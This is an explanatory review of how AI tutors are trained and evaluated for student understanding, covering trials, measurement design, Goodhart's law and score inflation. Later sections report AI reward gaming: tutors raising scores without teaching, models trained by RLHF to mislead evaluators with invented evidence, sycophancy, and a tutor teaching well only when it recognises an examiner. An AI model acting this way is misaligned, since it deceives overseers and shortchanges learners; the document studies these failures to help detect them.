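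Scarlatos, Baraniuk and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM-based Tutors to Improve Student Learning Outcomes in Dialogues*, rewarded single messages instead of whole conversations. They collected several possible replies to a student from human tutors and language models, and gave each reply the score

$$s=\lambda y+(1-\lambda)r.$$

Here $y$ is the probability, according to a model of students, that the student's next answer will be correct, and $r$ is GPT-4o's grade of the reply for accuracy, useful hints, encouragement and not giving away the answer. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model was trained to prefer the replies that scored higher with $\lambda=0.5$.

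The student model predicted correct answers 65% of the time after the trained tutor's messages, compared with 49% for GPT-4o and 45% for human tutors. The trained tutor scored 9.37 out of 10 for teaching quality, and GPT-4o scored 9.40.

One conversation shows how the tutor achieved this. A student has miscalculated Chloe's profit from buying strawberries at $50 a dozen and selling them at $30 a half-dozen. A human tutor reminded the student of the cost and said to try again, which gave a 33% predicted chance of success. GPT-4o worked out the profit on a half-dozen and asked for the total, which gave 59%. The trained tutor asked for $50 divided by 2, which gave 84%.

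Breaking a problem into steps is often good teaching, but a tutor can also raise the predicted chance of a correct answer by asking easier questions, without improving the student's understanding. The grade for teaching quality discourages this only if the grader notices. Scarlatos and colleagues found that most of the tutor's questions were not trivial, though some needed only simple arithmetic. A better reward would compare the student's success on a fixed set of questions before and after the lesson.

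The evidence about real pupils is also indirect, because the trained tutor never taught any. The student model was tested on conversations between people acting as tutors and GPT-3.5 acting as the students. Given one correct and one incorrect reply from those conversations, it rated the correct one as more likely 76% of the time. Two university students also compared messages at 50 points in ten conversations and ranked the trained tutor's highest on average. However, their rankings hardly agreed with each other (a correlation of 0.06, where 1 is perfect agreement) or with the student model (0.08).

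Simulated students may also make different mistakes from people. Mancoridis and colleagues found that models can define a concept correctly and then misapply it in ways that seem unlike human errors. A tutor trained on such a student could become good at correcting mistakes that few pupils make. *PEARL* (2026) tries to make the simulation more faithful by modelling the student's knowledge and choice of actions separately, so that designers can control each. This could produce a student that knows a method but doesn't use it, as often happens with real pupils. Designers would still have to compare how it behaves with how pupils behave.

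### Explanations that a student model can follow

Cetin, Zhao and Tang (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling*, trained a model to explain solutions it already had. The teacher receives a problem and its solution, and writes the reasoning that connects them. Its reward is

$$r=r^{\text{SS}}-\lambda r^{\text{KL}}.$$

The first term is high if a student model, given the problem and the explanation, assigns a high probability to the correct solution. This is close to applying the logarithmic scoring rule to each word or part of a word in the solution. The term combines the average score with the lowest one, so that the teacher can't neglect one difficult part without lowering the term.

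An explanation that simply repeated the solution would score very well on the first term, and the second term prevents this. It compares the probabilities that the teacher and the student assign to each next word of the explanation. The teacher has the solution, while the student has only the problem and the explanation so far. If the answer appears suddenly in the explanation, the student assigns it a very low probability and the teacher loses reward. Each step therefore has to make sense to a reader who doesn't yet know the solution.

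To test transfer, Cetin and colleagues trained new student models on the trained teacher's explanations of about 17,000 problems, then gave them different problems in mathematics and science. The table shows the students' average scores on three benchmarks. The comparison group learned from explanations that much larger models had written and earlier projects had filtered and edited.

| Student model | Before training | Trained on edited explanations from larger models | Trained on the new teacher's explanations |
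|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 39.2% | 46.6% | 49.5% |
| 32 billion parameters | 53.2% | 71.5% | 73.2% |

The new teacher had only 7 billion parameters, and nobody edited its explanations. Its advantage was larger when the students saw only 1,000 examples. The smaller student then scored 47.4% against 42.4%, and the larger one 71.4% against 65.6%. This is good evidence that teaching ability differs from problem-solving ability, at least when the students are language models.

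Cetin and colleagues didn't test the explanations on people, who may find an explanation that suits a language model too long or repetitive. The reward also assumes that the solution is correct. If the solution were wrong, the teacher would still get a higher reward for making it look like a natural conclusion. Cetin and colleagues used problems with known answers, but anyone using the teacher on open questions would need to check the solution separately.

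### Learning measured in people

In *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) optimised a system for what people learned and then tested it on people. Participants chose the better of two sets of exercises for a fictional person, such as Daniel, a 31-year-old cook who wants to become more flexible and lose weight. For each question, the system could offer no help, an explanation alone, a recommendation with an explanation, or both on request. The system's recommendation was wrong for about a quarter of the questions, to make the task realistic.

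The reward was

$$r=(1-\lambda)p+\lambda d,$$

where $p$ is 1 if the participant answers the current question correctly, and $d$ is 1 if she later answers a question about the same concept correctly without help. One version of the system used $\lambda=0$ and aimed only at accuracy. Another used $\lambda=1$ and aimed only at learning.

The team first gave 142 people different kinds of help at random. They used the results to estimate which kind worked best in each of 64 situations, defined by the concept, whether the AI was right, what the person knew, and how much the person enjoyed thinking hard, a trait psychologists call *need for cognition*. When help was optional, people who scored low on this trait rarely asked for it, while high scorers asked for it more than twice as often.

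The team then ran two experiments, with 316 and 964 participants. In both, people made significantly more accurate decisions with the accuracy version than with any other kind of support. The learning version produced significantly more learning than the accuracy version only in the first experiment, and only among people with low need for cognition. Harvard's engineering school described the study as a possible answer to over-reliance on AI, but its account reported the gain in accuracy and omitted the weaker result for learning.

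A reward that measures learning directly can therefore fail to produce much learning. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that the system had too few useful actions to choose from, since they knew of only one kind of help that a study had shown to improve learning, an explanation without a recommendation. The reward signal was also weak. In the training data, each person answered only one test question per concept after four practice questions, so a lucky guess counted as learning. The payment rate implies that those sessions lasted about 11 minutes, which left people little time to learn or forget the concepts.

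The measure is still closer to understanding than those used with simulated students, because people had to answer a new question without help. It does not test whether they could explain their choice or would remember the idea a month later. A designer could add both to the reward, but she would have to wait a month for the memory result, and the system would need more varied ways of teaching than showing or hiding a recommendation.

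## Measuring what people understand after working with AI

A person who gives the right answer with an AI system's help may understand no more than she did before. Psychologists distinguish *performance*, which is what someone can do during or just after practice, from *learning*, which is a lasting change in what she knows or can do. *Learning Versus Performance* (Soderstrom and Bjork, 2015) reviews decades of experiments in which one changed without the other. In one classic experiment, rats explored a maze for ten days without finding food, and made as many errors as rats that never got any. When the experimenters put food at the end on day 11, the rats quickly did about as well as those that had found food there every day, because they had already learned the maze without showing it.

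Performance can also improve without much learning. A swimmer who practises one stroke for 20 minutes before starting the next will usually improve faster during the session than one who keeps switching, but will retain less. Soderstrom and Bjork report that the conditions that cause the most errors during practice often produce the most learning. An AI assistant that prevents errors could therefore raise performance and reduce learning.

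### How to run the test

A sound measurement has five parts, and each rules out a different mistake.

1. *A test before the lesson* shows what people already knew. Without it, an evaluator may credit the AI with knowledge they brought with them.
2. *A comparison group*, chosen at random, learns the same material without the AI. People often improve just by practising or by taking a similar test twice, and those who choose to use AI may differ from those who don't.
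3. *A test afterwards without the AI* rules out the possibility that the AI did the work.
4. *A delayed test* rules out answers that people remember for only a few minutes. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) suggests waiting 7 to 14 days.
5. *A transfer test* sets problems that differ from those in the lesson, so that people can't pass by repeating answers or steps. Pan and Bjork (2020) define transfer as applying knowledge wherever it is relevant, not only in situations that match the instruction.

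The third part can interfere with the fourth because taking a test is also practice. If everybody takes an early test, the delayed score reflects both the lesson and the early test. An evaluator can separate the two effects by randomly excusing some people in each group from the early test.

Researchers usually report the result as an effect size,

$$d=\frac{\text{average with AI}-\text{average without AI}}{s},$$

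where $s$ is the standard deviation (SD), a measure of how widely people's scores vary. An effect of 0.2 SD would move an average learner from the middle of the comparison group to just above 58% of it.

Two experiments show how much the rule for excluding participants matters. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) had people solve fraction problems with or without GPT-5, then gave everyone three more without AI. In the first experiment, they excluded anyone who failed an attention check or solved fewer than 3 of the 12 practice problems. Since the AI could solve those problems for its users, this removed 43 of the 163 people without AI but only 6 of the 191 with it. The AI group kept its weakest members and scored 0.45 SD lower. In the second experiment, they excluded people based on a test taken before the AI was available.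 The groups then lost similar shares of people, and the gap shrank to 0.20 SD.

Evaluators also have to make sure that the comparison group works without AI. In the first pilot for Shen and Tamkin (2026), *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, 35% of that group used AI anyway, and about a quarter still did in the second pilot, despite explicit warnings. The researchers then moved to a platform that let them record people's screens. The recordings showed that people were also scrolling through the quiz to find questions that gave away the answers to others. Putting the questions on separate pages reduced this.

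### One tutor, three verdicts

In an invented example, a school randomly assigns 200 pupils to learn to divide fractions from either an AI tutor or a textbook. Both groups average 40% on a test beforehand.

| Test | Tutor group | Textbook group | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice problems, with the tutor or textbook available | 90% | 65% | +25 |
| Similar problems a week later, with neither | 61% | 60% | +1 |
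| New kinds of problem a week later, with neither | 38% | 50% | −12 |

Judging by the assisted scores, the school should buy the tutor. The tutor is no better than the textbook on the unassisted scores, and it is worse on the transfer scores. With 100 pupils in each group and a standard deviation of 20 points, each difference has a margin of error of about 5.5 points. Chance could easily explain the difference in unassisted scores, but not the other two.

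All three results make sense if the tutor prompted every step of the rule "turn the second fraction upside down and multiply". A week later its pupils still remember the rule, but they can't work out how many three-quarter-litre jugs six litres of water would fill, or say why dividing by a half makes a number bigger. The textbook pupils drew diagrams, made more mistakes while practising and can answer more of these questions.

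The first row might be the right one to use for a cook who will always have the tutor in her kitchen. If the objective is understanding, the third row matters most. Averaging the three differences would give the tutor a lead of almost 5 points and hide its failure.

### Why asking people isn't enough

It would be much cheaper to ask the pupils whether they understood. However, learners can be fooled by their own performance during training, as Bjork (1999) warned, and they can also be wrong about things they have used for years. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes how the psychologists Rozenblit and Keil demonstrated this:

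1. People learned to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding.
2. They rated how well they understood the workings of 48 things, such as a zip and a can opener.
3. They wrote a step-by-step causal explanation of four of them.
4. They answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, then read an expert's explanation.
5. They rated their understanding again.

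People rated their understanding of how something works lower after they tried to explain it. Rozenblit and Keil called this initial overconfidence the *illusion of explanatory depth*. It was larger for mechanisms than for film plots, facts such as capital cities, or procedures such as cooking pasta. Other researchers have found it in children and experts.

One possible reason people overestimate their understanding is that they confuse knowing how to use a thing with knowing how it works. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* points out that someone who asks how a wireless speaker works usually wants to know how to connect her phone, not how short-range radio operates. Similarly, someone who can get a working program out of an AI system may feel that she understands the program. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* adds that people may believe they know whatever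 they can easily get from a search engine or an AI. Chatbots also explain things fluently, which can make matters worse. According to *Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding*, learners seem especially prone to overestimate their understanding when someone has just explained a thing to them.

Messeri and Crockett (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, argue that scientists are vulnerable too. Nobody can master a whole field, so each scientist relies on colleagues and has to judge whom to trust. Experiments suggest that people are readier to trust AI with work that seems objective, analytical, difficult and plentiful, which describes much of science. Scientists who treat an AI system as a trusted colleague may then mistake what it supplies for their own understanding. Messeri and Crockett expect this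 whether the AI summarises papers, stands in for human subjects, analyses data or reviews manuscripts, and they describe three illusions:

- *Explanatory depth.* Scientists think they understand a phenomenon more deeply than they do.
- *Exploratory breadth.* They think they are considering every testable hypothesis, when they are considering only those that AI tools can test.
- *Objectivity.* They think the AI has no point of view, or represents all of them, when it reflects its developers and training data.

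More accurate systems wouldn't remove these illusions and might strengthen them, because scientists would have more reason to trust the systems. Messeri and Crockett argue from research on trust and reasoning, and did not measure the illusions in laboratories that use AI. An evaluator could test for the first illusion by asking a scientist to explain her result without help. That wouldn't reveal the second, since she might perfectly explain every hypothesis she tested without noticing the ones she left out. To detect the second, the evaluator would have to compare the questions that laboratories pursue with and without AI.

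Self-ratings carry some information about performance. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), people completed a task with or without AI and then did further rounds without it. Within each group, those who rated their success more highly tended to have done better (correlations of 0.41 and 0.43). But people who had used AI also rated their unassisted success higher than the others did, though their scores were not reliably better. A survey could therefore help researchers identify the stronger learners and still mislead them about whether the AI had helped. Assisted scores were misleading too, because people who did better with the AI tended to do worse without it (a correlation of −0.31).

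### What the trials found

The best-known warning comes from a trial in Turkish high schools. Bastani and colleagues (2025) gave some pupils unrestricted access to GPT-4 while they practised mathematics. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) reports that, among roughly 1,000 pupils, those with access did 48% better in practice than those without it, but 17% worse in a later exam taken without AI. A second version of the tool reduced the harm by giving teacher-designed hints instead of solutions. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) reports that pupils who used this version scored 0.18 SD higher in the later exam than those who used the unrestricted one.

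Kestin and colleagues (2025) compared a structured AI tutor with an active-learning class in a university physics course, a harder standard than a lecture or no teaching. Students learned more in less time with the tutor, and felt more engaged and motivated, according to *AI-supported virtual laboratory for flipped physics learning*. The result supports that tutor, but doesn't show what would happen if a university gave students an ordinary chatbot.

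In a trial from the AI company Anthropic, Shen and Tamkin studied 52 programmers learning Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. All of them knew Python, but none had used Trio. They had up to 35 minutes for two tasks, and half of them had an assistant, based on GPT-4o, that could write the complete solution. Everyone then took a 27-point quiz without AI. The AI group scored 4.15 points lower (0.74 SD) and hadn't finished the tasks significantly faster. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code. The programmers without AI had run into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them on their own.

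Quiz scores seem to have depended on what people asked the assistant for. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and identified six patterns of use. Twelve people followed the three patterns that relied on the assistant to write or debug code, and the average score for each pattern was between 24% and 39%. Another twelve followed the three patterns that involved asking about concepts or asking for explanations, and those averages were between 65% and 86%. Two of these twelve began by copying the assistant's code, as the heaviest users did, but then asked questions about it. The groups are tiny, and people chose their own approach.

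*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) describes an ambitious attempt to teach four grandmasters chess concepts that AlphaZero used but people did not seem to know. In one position, most players would capture with a rook to attack the enemy king, but AlphaZero moves its queen back and slowly regroups on the other side of the board. All four grandmasters got better at finding such moves. However, the study compared them only with their own earlier results, so getting used to the puzzles could explain some of the improvement. The sample was also very small. If each grandmaster was equally likely to improve or get worse by chance, all four would improve one time in 16.

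Contractor and Reyes ran the trial that comes closest to the full procedure. They gave 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College in the United States up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay. Half were allowed to use any AI tool, and about 70% of those did. All the students took a test without AI immediately afterwards, and about a week later they took another test and wrote an essay on a new question.

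| Unaided measure | Effect of access to AI | Chance of a gap this large if AI had no effect |
|---|---|---|
| Test straight afterwards | +0.28 SD | 2% |
| Test a week later | +0.21 SD | 7% |
| Essay quality a week later | +0.24 SD | 8% |

The first result may be a little too high, because students in the AI group broke the rules more often during that test. Excluding those who admitted it reduces the effect to 0.15 SD. A week later, nobody was seen breaking the rules or admitted to it. Rule-breaking is therefore less likely to have biased the later results, though they are less certain. The new essay question is a modest test of transfer, since students had to make a different argument about the same subject.

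Both groups of students thought they had learned about the same amount, even though the AI group did better on the tests. When Contractor and Reyes later asked students to estimate AI's effect on their scores, those who had worked without it guessed 25.5 percentage points, while the measured effect on that test was 3.9 points.

Liu and colleagues found that using AI did harm on average in three experiments with 1,222 people, two on fractions and one on reading comprehension. In the second fractions experiment, people who had practised with AI solved 71% of the final problems, compared with 77% for those who had practised without it. The AI group also skipped 10% of the problems, compared with 7%, though this difference could be due to chance. Even if the AI group had skipped only 7% and solved all the extra problems, it would have closed only half of the gap. The harm may therefore have come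 partly from lost motivation and partly from weaker skill.

### Why the results differ

These trials tested different kinds of help. Contractor and Reyes describe two opposing effects. An AI that explains things makes an hour of reading more productive, while an AI that writes the essay removes a reason to read. Whether a person learns more or less overall depends on which effect is larger. In their own trial, students who used AI only to do the work for them submitted much better essays than the comparison group, but this advantage had disappeared a week later when they worked without AI.

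Comparisons between types of user can mislead because people choose how they use AI. In Liu and colleagues' second experiment, people who said they mainly asked for answers solved 65% of the final problems, while those who asked for hints solved 76%. But people who had access to the AI and said they never used it solved 89%, compared with 77% in the group that had no AI. Neither group had any help, so the difference probably reflects who chose to work alone. A test of three easy problems beforehand had not detected this difference.

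Experiments that assign people at random to different ways of using the same AI tool avoid this problem. Contractor and Reyes found six.

| How researchers steered people | Effect on later test scores |
|---|---|
| A tutoring prompt that withheld answers | +0.18 SD |
| Written guidance | +0.22 SD |
| A structured sequence of prompts | +0.78 SD |
| A requirement to take notes | +0.13 to +0.14 SD |
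| A tutor that guided students in steps | No clear difference from ChatGPT |
| Written guidance, in another trial | No gain, though students pasted in fewer questions |

This is the best evidence that design matters, though two of the six attempts failed. The system Buçinca and colleagues optimised for learning also had mixed results.

The time students spend working also matters. Contractor and Reyes gave both groups the same 35 minutes, and both used nearly all of it. Outside a laboratory, students may use AI to finish sooner, and schools can't assume they will spend the time they save on more study. In a study of Chinese secondary pupils by Strömberg and colleagues, the loss in exam scores was concentrated among those who finished their homework fastest. AI users who took as long as other pupils scored the same.

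The trials also differed in their incentives. Contractor and Reyes rewarded correct test answers and good essays with lottery tickets. Shen and Tamkin told people to finish as fast as they could and paid everyone the same. Liu and colleagues also paid nothing extra for correct answers. Contractor and Reyes found a benefit, while the other two trials found harm. Because the trials differed in many other ways too, only an experiment that varied the incentive could show whether it was the cause.

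What people already know may also matter. Autor and colleagues found that an AI drafting assistant improved senior patent lawyers' later unassisted work, but not junior lawyers'. A senior lawyer can compare the draft with cases she remembers, while a junior lawyer may not see why a clause is there.

The tests measured different things. In the fractions experiments, participants attempted three more problems minutes after practising. The programmers had to find errors and explain concepts, but nobody checked what they remembered a week later. None of these trials included all the questions that the philosophers' accounts of understanding would require, such as how the subject would change if one part of it were different. People may score higher on a multiple-choice test because they know more facts, rather than because they see better how the facts connect.

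Some of the disagreement is probably due to chance. A trial needs about $16/d^2$ people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of $d$ standard deviations (SD). Detecting an effect of 0.2 SD therefore takes about 400 people per group, but Contractor and Reyes had only about 105. They also pooled 14 other trials that gave students AI and later tested them without it, and found an average gain of 0.19 SD (95% confidence interval 0.08 to 0.29). That average mixes chatbots with specially built tutors, so we can't use it to predict the effect of any one of them.

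*Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, which also pools many studies, found no significant differences by task type, course length, testing method or model version. This is weaker evidence against the importance of design than it may appear, because the pooled studies differed in many ways at once, which can hide a real effect. The six steering experiments, by contrast, each changed how people used a single tool.

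All of these trials were short, and most used models that are now at least a year old. In *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, Fan (2026) argues that existing evidence can't show whether AI is eroding skills across a population. Companies' records show what people do with AI but not what they could do without it, while experiments measure unaided ability only in narrow groups. Fan proposes linking consenting users' records to their results on independent skill tests, and randomly varying whether the AI gives them answers, hints, feedback or an evaluation. People who agree to this may use AI more carefully than those who refuse, so the results would still need checking against a broader sample.

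## How measures of understanding are gamed and how to notice

Test results are easiest to trust when nothing depends on them. Training a tutor on pupils' scores, or buying whichever tutor scores best, creates pressure to raise the scores, and they can rise without pupils understanding more. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) calls this *proxy gaming*. An auditor who suspects it can start by asking what the system changed to get the higher score.

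### Four routes to a higher score

A system can change a score by changing the questions, the person who answers them, the answers or the judge who marks them.

| What the system changes | How the score rises | Example | Visible sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answers | The person receives or rehearses them | A tutor drills the questions in the exam bank | Scores drop when the examiner changes the numbers or wording |
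| The judge's impression | Weak answers look better to the marker | A tutor teaches pupils to fill their answers with technical terms | Approval rises but correctness doesn't |
| The recipient | Different people take the test, or the same people in a different state | A tutor discourages weak pupils until they drop out | Fewer people reach the test, or scores before the lesson fall |
| The question set | The test moves towards easy questions | A tutor that decides when a topic is ready for testing postpones the hard ones | Topics disappear from the test, and scores on a fixed set stay flat |

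Anyone who reads the transcripts can see when a tutor leaks a solution. Drilling is harder to spot because it looks like ordinary practice, and a secret code such as the memory palace may look like nonsense. On the second route, the judge's beliefs limit what the judge can notice, as with the reporter that learns to output what people would believe.

Average scores can rise a lot without any teaching if the pupils being tested change. Suppose 80 pupils in a class of 100 would score 70% and the other 20 would score 30%, for an average of 62%. If 15 of the weaker pupils give up before the exam, the average rises to almost 68%. A tutor rewarded for improvement could also gain by confusing pupils before the first test. An auditor should therefore count everyone who started and give the first test before the tutor has met anyone.

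### Goodhart's law in an exam

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four ways that optimising a measure $M$ can break its connection with a goal $G$. When the goal is understanding and the measure is a test, each of the four needs a different precaution.

*Regressional Goodhart* comes from error in the measure. Anyone who selects the highest score also selects for luck. If $M$ is $G$ plus an independent random error, both are normally distributed and the error averages zero, then

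$$\mathbb E[G\mid M]=\mu+\frac{\sigma_G^2}{\sigma_G^2+\sigma_\varepsilon^2}(M-\mu),$$

where $\mu$ is the average and $\sigma_G$ and $\sigma_\varepsilon$ are the standard deviations of the goal and the error. Suppose many versions of a tutor differ in the understanding they produce, and test error varies just as widely. The fraction is then one half, so a version that scores 12 points above average is probably only about 6 points better. A second test with new questions will give a fairer estimate.

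*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that this may be just the unavoidable error of using an imperfect measure, which is not what Goodhart's law is about. The highest-scoring tutor is indeed the best choice in this example, even though its score overstates how good it is.

The choice can be much worse if a few errors are very large. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that if extreme errors are common enough compared with extreme values of the goal, then among the top scores, a higher score goes with a worse result. Suppose 10 lessons out of 1,000 leak the exam. Their pupils score 100% but understand only 20% of the material, while pupils in the other lessons get accurate scores between 40% and 80%. A designer who keeps the ten lessons with the highest scores will keep the ten worst.

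*Extremal Goodhart* happens when optimisation pushes a measure outside the range where it worked. Ordinary pupils who answer quickly may understand fractions better than those who answer slowly. But if a tutor is trained to increase speed until its pupils answer within two seconds, they will have time only to recall an answer. *Embedded Agency* (2019) warns that this is harder to anticipate than regressional Goodhart, because behaviour can change sharply as optimisation gets stronger. A trial with a weak tutor may therefore not reveal the problem.

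*Causal Goodhart* happens when somebody raises the measure in a way that doesn't advance the goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of answer length. Informative answers may be both longer and better, but making an answer longer doesn't make it more informative. Similarly, pupils who understand circuits tend to use the word "resistance" correctly, but a tutor can teach a pupil to use the word without helping them understand circuits.

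Manheim and Garrabrant describe a teacher who trains general test-taking skills, which weakens the connection between pupils' scores on two different tests. An auditor who checks one multiple-choice exam with another can be misled by such training, because both scores will rise if the tutor has taught pupils to eliminate unlikely options. The second test should use a different format.

*Adversarial Goodhart* requires another agent with its own goals. A publisher that earns a bonus for exam results might obtain the questions, or a tutor might recognise an examiner's account and teach properly only on that account. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* left this variant out because its models weren't capable enough to manipulate the measure. It cautioned that its results might not hold for models that are capable enough.

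### Score inflation in schools

Schools provided evidence of this problem long before AI tutors did. Daniel Koretz, an education researcher at Harvard, studies *score inflation*, a rise in test scores that exceeds any rise in learning. He compares scores on a test that has consequences for schools with scores on one that doesn't.

Koretz's best-known example comes from Kentucky. The state test measured much the same skills as the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal test, so scores on both should have moved together. Between 1992 and 1994, fourth-graders' reading scores rose sharply on the state test but fell slightly on NAEP, as Education Week (2008) reports. Koretz concluded that "the gains in the state test were bogus."

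An invented calculation shows how this can happen without cheating. Suppose a reading course covers 100 skills, the state test always uses the same 20, and pupils have mastered half of the skills in each group. Teachers then spend more time on the 20. Pupils now know 90% of the tested skills but only 40% of the other 80. The state score rises from 50% to 90%, while the share of the whole course that pupils know is

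$$0.2\times90\%+0.8\times40\%=50\%,$$

exactly what it was before. A second test that samples all 100 skills would show no gain.

Critics disagree with Koretz about the cause of score inflation. *Dan Koretz's Big Con*, in the Nonpartisan Education Review, accepts that inflation is real and common, but it blames lax test security for the worst of it and says that experiments on coaching find only modest effects. The two explanations call for different precautions from an auditor. Keeping the exam secure prevents leaks, but teachers can still predict which skills will appear, so the questions also have to vary from year to year.

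### Approval without accuracy

Training can produce a system that impresses its judges even if nobody intends that result. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), which developers often use, people rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and training pushes the first model towards answers with high predicted ratings. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether RLHF made answers better or only more convincing.

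Wen and colleagues trained models on two tasks. In the first, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. They used two rewards for this task, one derived from people's verdicts on similar arguments and the other from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote for the better of two replies. In the second task, a model wrote a program. The researchers had noticed that evaluators mostly tried a few simple tests, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem.

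They then asked people to judge answers from before and after training, using 250 questions for each task. For the reading task, 35 experienced readers had three minutes per answer. For the programming task, 10 students had ten minutes per program and could run it. Participants earned more money for correct verdicts and didn't know which version had produced an answer.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Wrong verdicts, before and after training | Wrong answers accepted, before and after training |
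|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, verdicts on arguments | 6.0 | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved on either task. After the model was trained on verdicts about arguments, readers judged its answers less accurately than chance. The readers used their full three minutes in both cases, and the students spent slightly longer on the later programs, so laziness doesn't explain this.

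The trained reading model invented more convincing evidence, including statistics, and defended wrong answers more consistently. The programs became harder to read, so evaluators had to rely on their own tests. One faulty program passed every test an evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The earlier model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the full set, yet its faults were easier to notice because it failed the evaluator's first test.

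In a control run, Wen and colleagues trained on true correctness instead. The model gave more correct answers, and its wrong ones misled people far less often. This suggests the flawed reward caused most of the problem. The study used small, old models and strict time limits. It also measured whether people accepted answers, not what they understood, though a reader who becomes certain of a false answer because of an invented statistic has not gained understanding.

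Later work has mostly tried to explain such results. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) notes that correctness fell by 1.8 points while approval rose by 9.4, and argues that training can make a model shift abruptly to a persuasive style when the reward is wrong. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) describes a mechanism for *sycophancy*, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. If raters favour replies that match a question's premise, the reward model learns to reward agreement, and further training amplifies the tendency. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) cites OpenAI's withdrawal in April 2025 of a GPT-4o update that had made the model excessively flattering.

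The ratings may also be unreliable before training begins. When Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues removed the most inconsistent raters from existing data, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful reversed for 18.6% of prompts (*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, 2026). Ratings of explanations may be steadier than ratings of harm. A designer can check by asking people to rate the same explanation twice, some days apart.

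### What persuasion shows about understanding

More recent models can persuade people better than experts can. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) report four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a human persuader, and rated it again.

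The persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They had chosen the topics, prepared for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Compared with a chat about something unrelated, the debaters moved people by 8.3 points, and the AI systems moved them by 4.6 points more. In the fourth experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to charity. Professional fundraisers increased the average gift by about 7p, and Claude Opus 4.6 by about 21p.

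The AI systems seem to have won by supplying more information. They wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to roughly human length and speed, its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. People's ratings of how much they had learned also fell, by about 12 points out of 100.

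Across 13 groups of conversations, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. People hardly noticed falsehoods. The share of false claims had almost no correlation (0.05) with their sense that the other party had made things up. False claims were also linked as strongly as true ones to a feeling of having learned a lot. A reward based on the question "how much did you learn?" could therefore favour a tutor that makes many claims quickly, whether or not they are true.

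None of this shows that the people who changed their minds understood less. Some models were more accurate than the human persuaders, and a good argument can persuade people by helping them understand an issue. Hackenburg and colleagues couldn't tell whether each claim added something, whether a longer list was more likely to include the one argument that mattered to someone, or whether people took the number of claims as a sign of a strong case. To distinguish learning from being impressed, an evaluator would have to ask people to explain the policy, predict its effects and identify the false claims.

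Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later. Among those who replied, the AI systems' effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was too small to detect. Neither the initial effect nor its decline shows whether people understood the policy, because someone may be persuaded without understanding it, or may drift back to an old opinion and still remember how it works.

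### When clarity ends an inquiry

People tend to overrate their understanding, and the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen argues in *The seductions of clarity* that doing so also keeps them from discovering the mistake. Nobody has time to investigate everything, so people need a quick sign that they have thought enough. Confusion prompts them to keep thinking, and a feeling of clarity prompts them to stop. Anyone who can produce that feeling artificially can get them to stop before they find the flaws in their understanding.

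To explain how understanding can be faked, Nguyen asks what real understanding feels like. Scattered facts fall into place, which is pleasant, and then new things feel easy to explain. A conspiracy theory provides both feelings because it has an explanation for every event, including any evidence against it. Its inventor has an advantage over an honest teacher because he can adjust the story to be satisfying without keeping it true.

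Nguyen's argument rests partly on experiments in which people were more likely to believe statements that were familiar or printed in a legible typeface. He presents his wider claim as a plausible hypothesis that needs more testing. If he is right, an AI tutor rewarded for pupils' satisfaction could learn to give neat explanations that leave out the difficult parts. The pupils would ask fewer questions, and the developer might take this as a sign that they understood.

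Simple scores can have the same effect on the developer. A university where Nguyen worked coded test results as evidence for its official learning outcomes, and a database linked those outcomes to the university's "core values". Staff could easily justify a course by citing its numbers and feel that they had a firm grasp of its quality. That ease made them less likely to ask whether the numbers measured a good education.

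In *Value Capture* (2024), Nguyen describes a couple on holiday in Europe who skipped the opera and cancelled dinners with friends to meet their step counters' daily targets. *Value capture* happens when someone with rich or developing values encounters a simplified version of them, usually a number, and lets that version guide their decisions instead. A laboratory that set out to help children understand science could come to care mainly about its benchmark score. This is harder to correct than ordinary gaming because the people who should object to a misleading score now care mainly about raising it.

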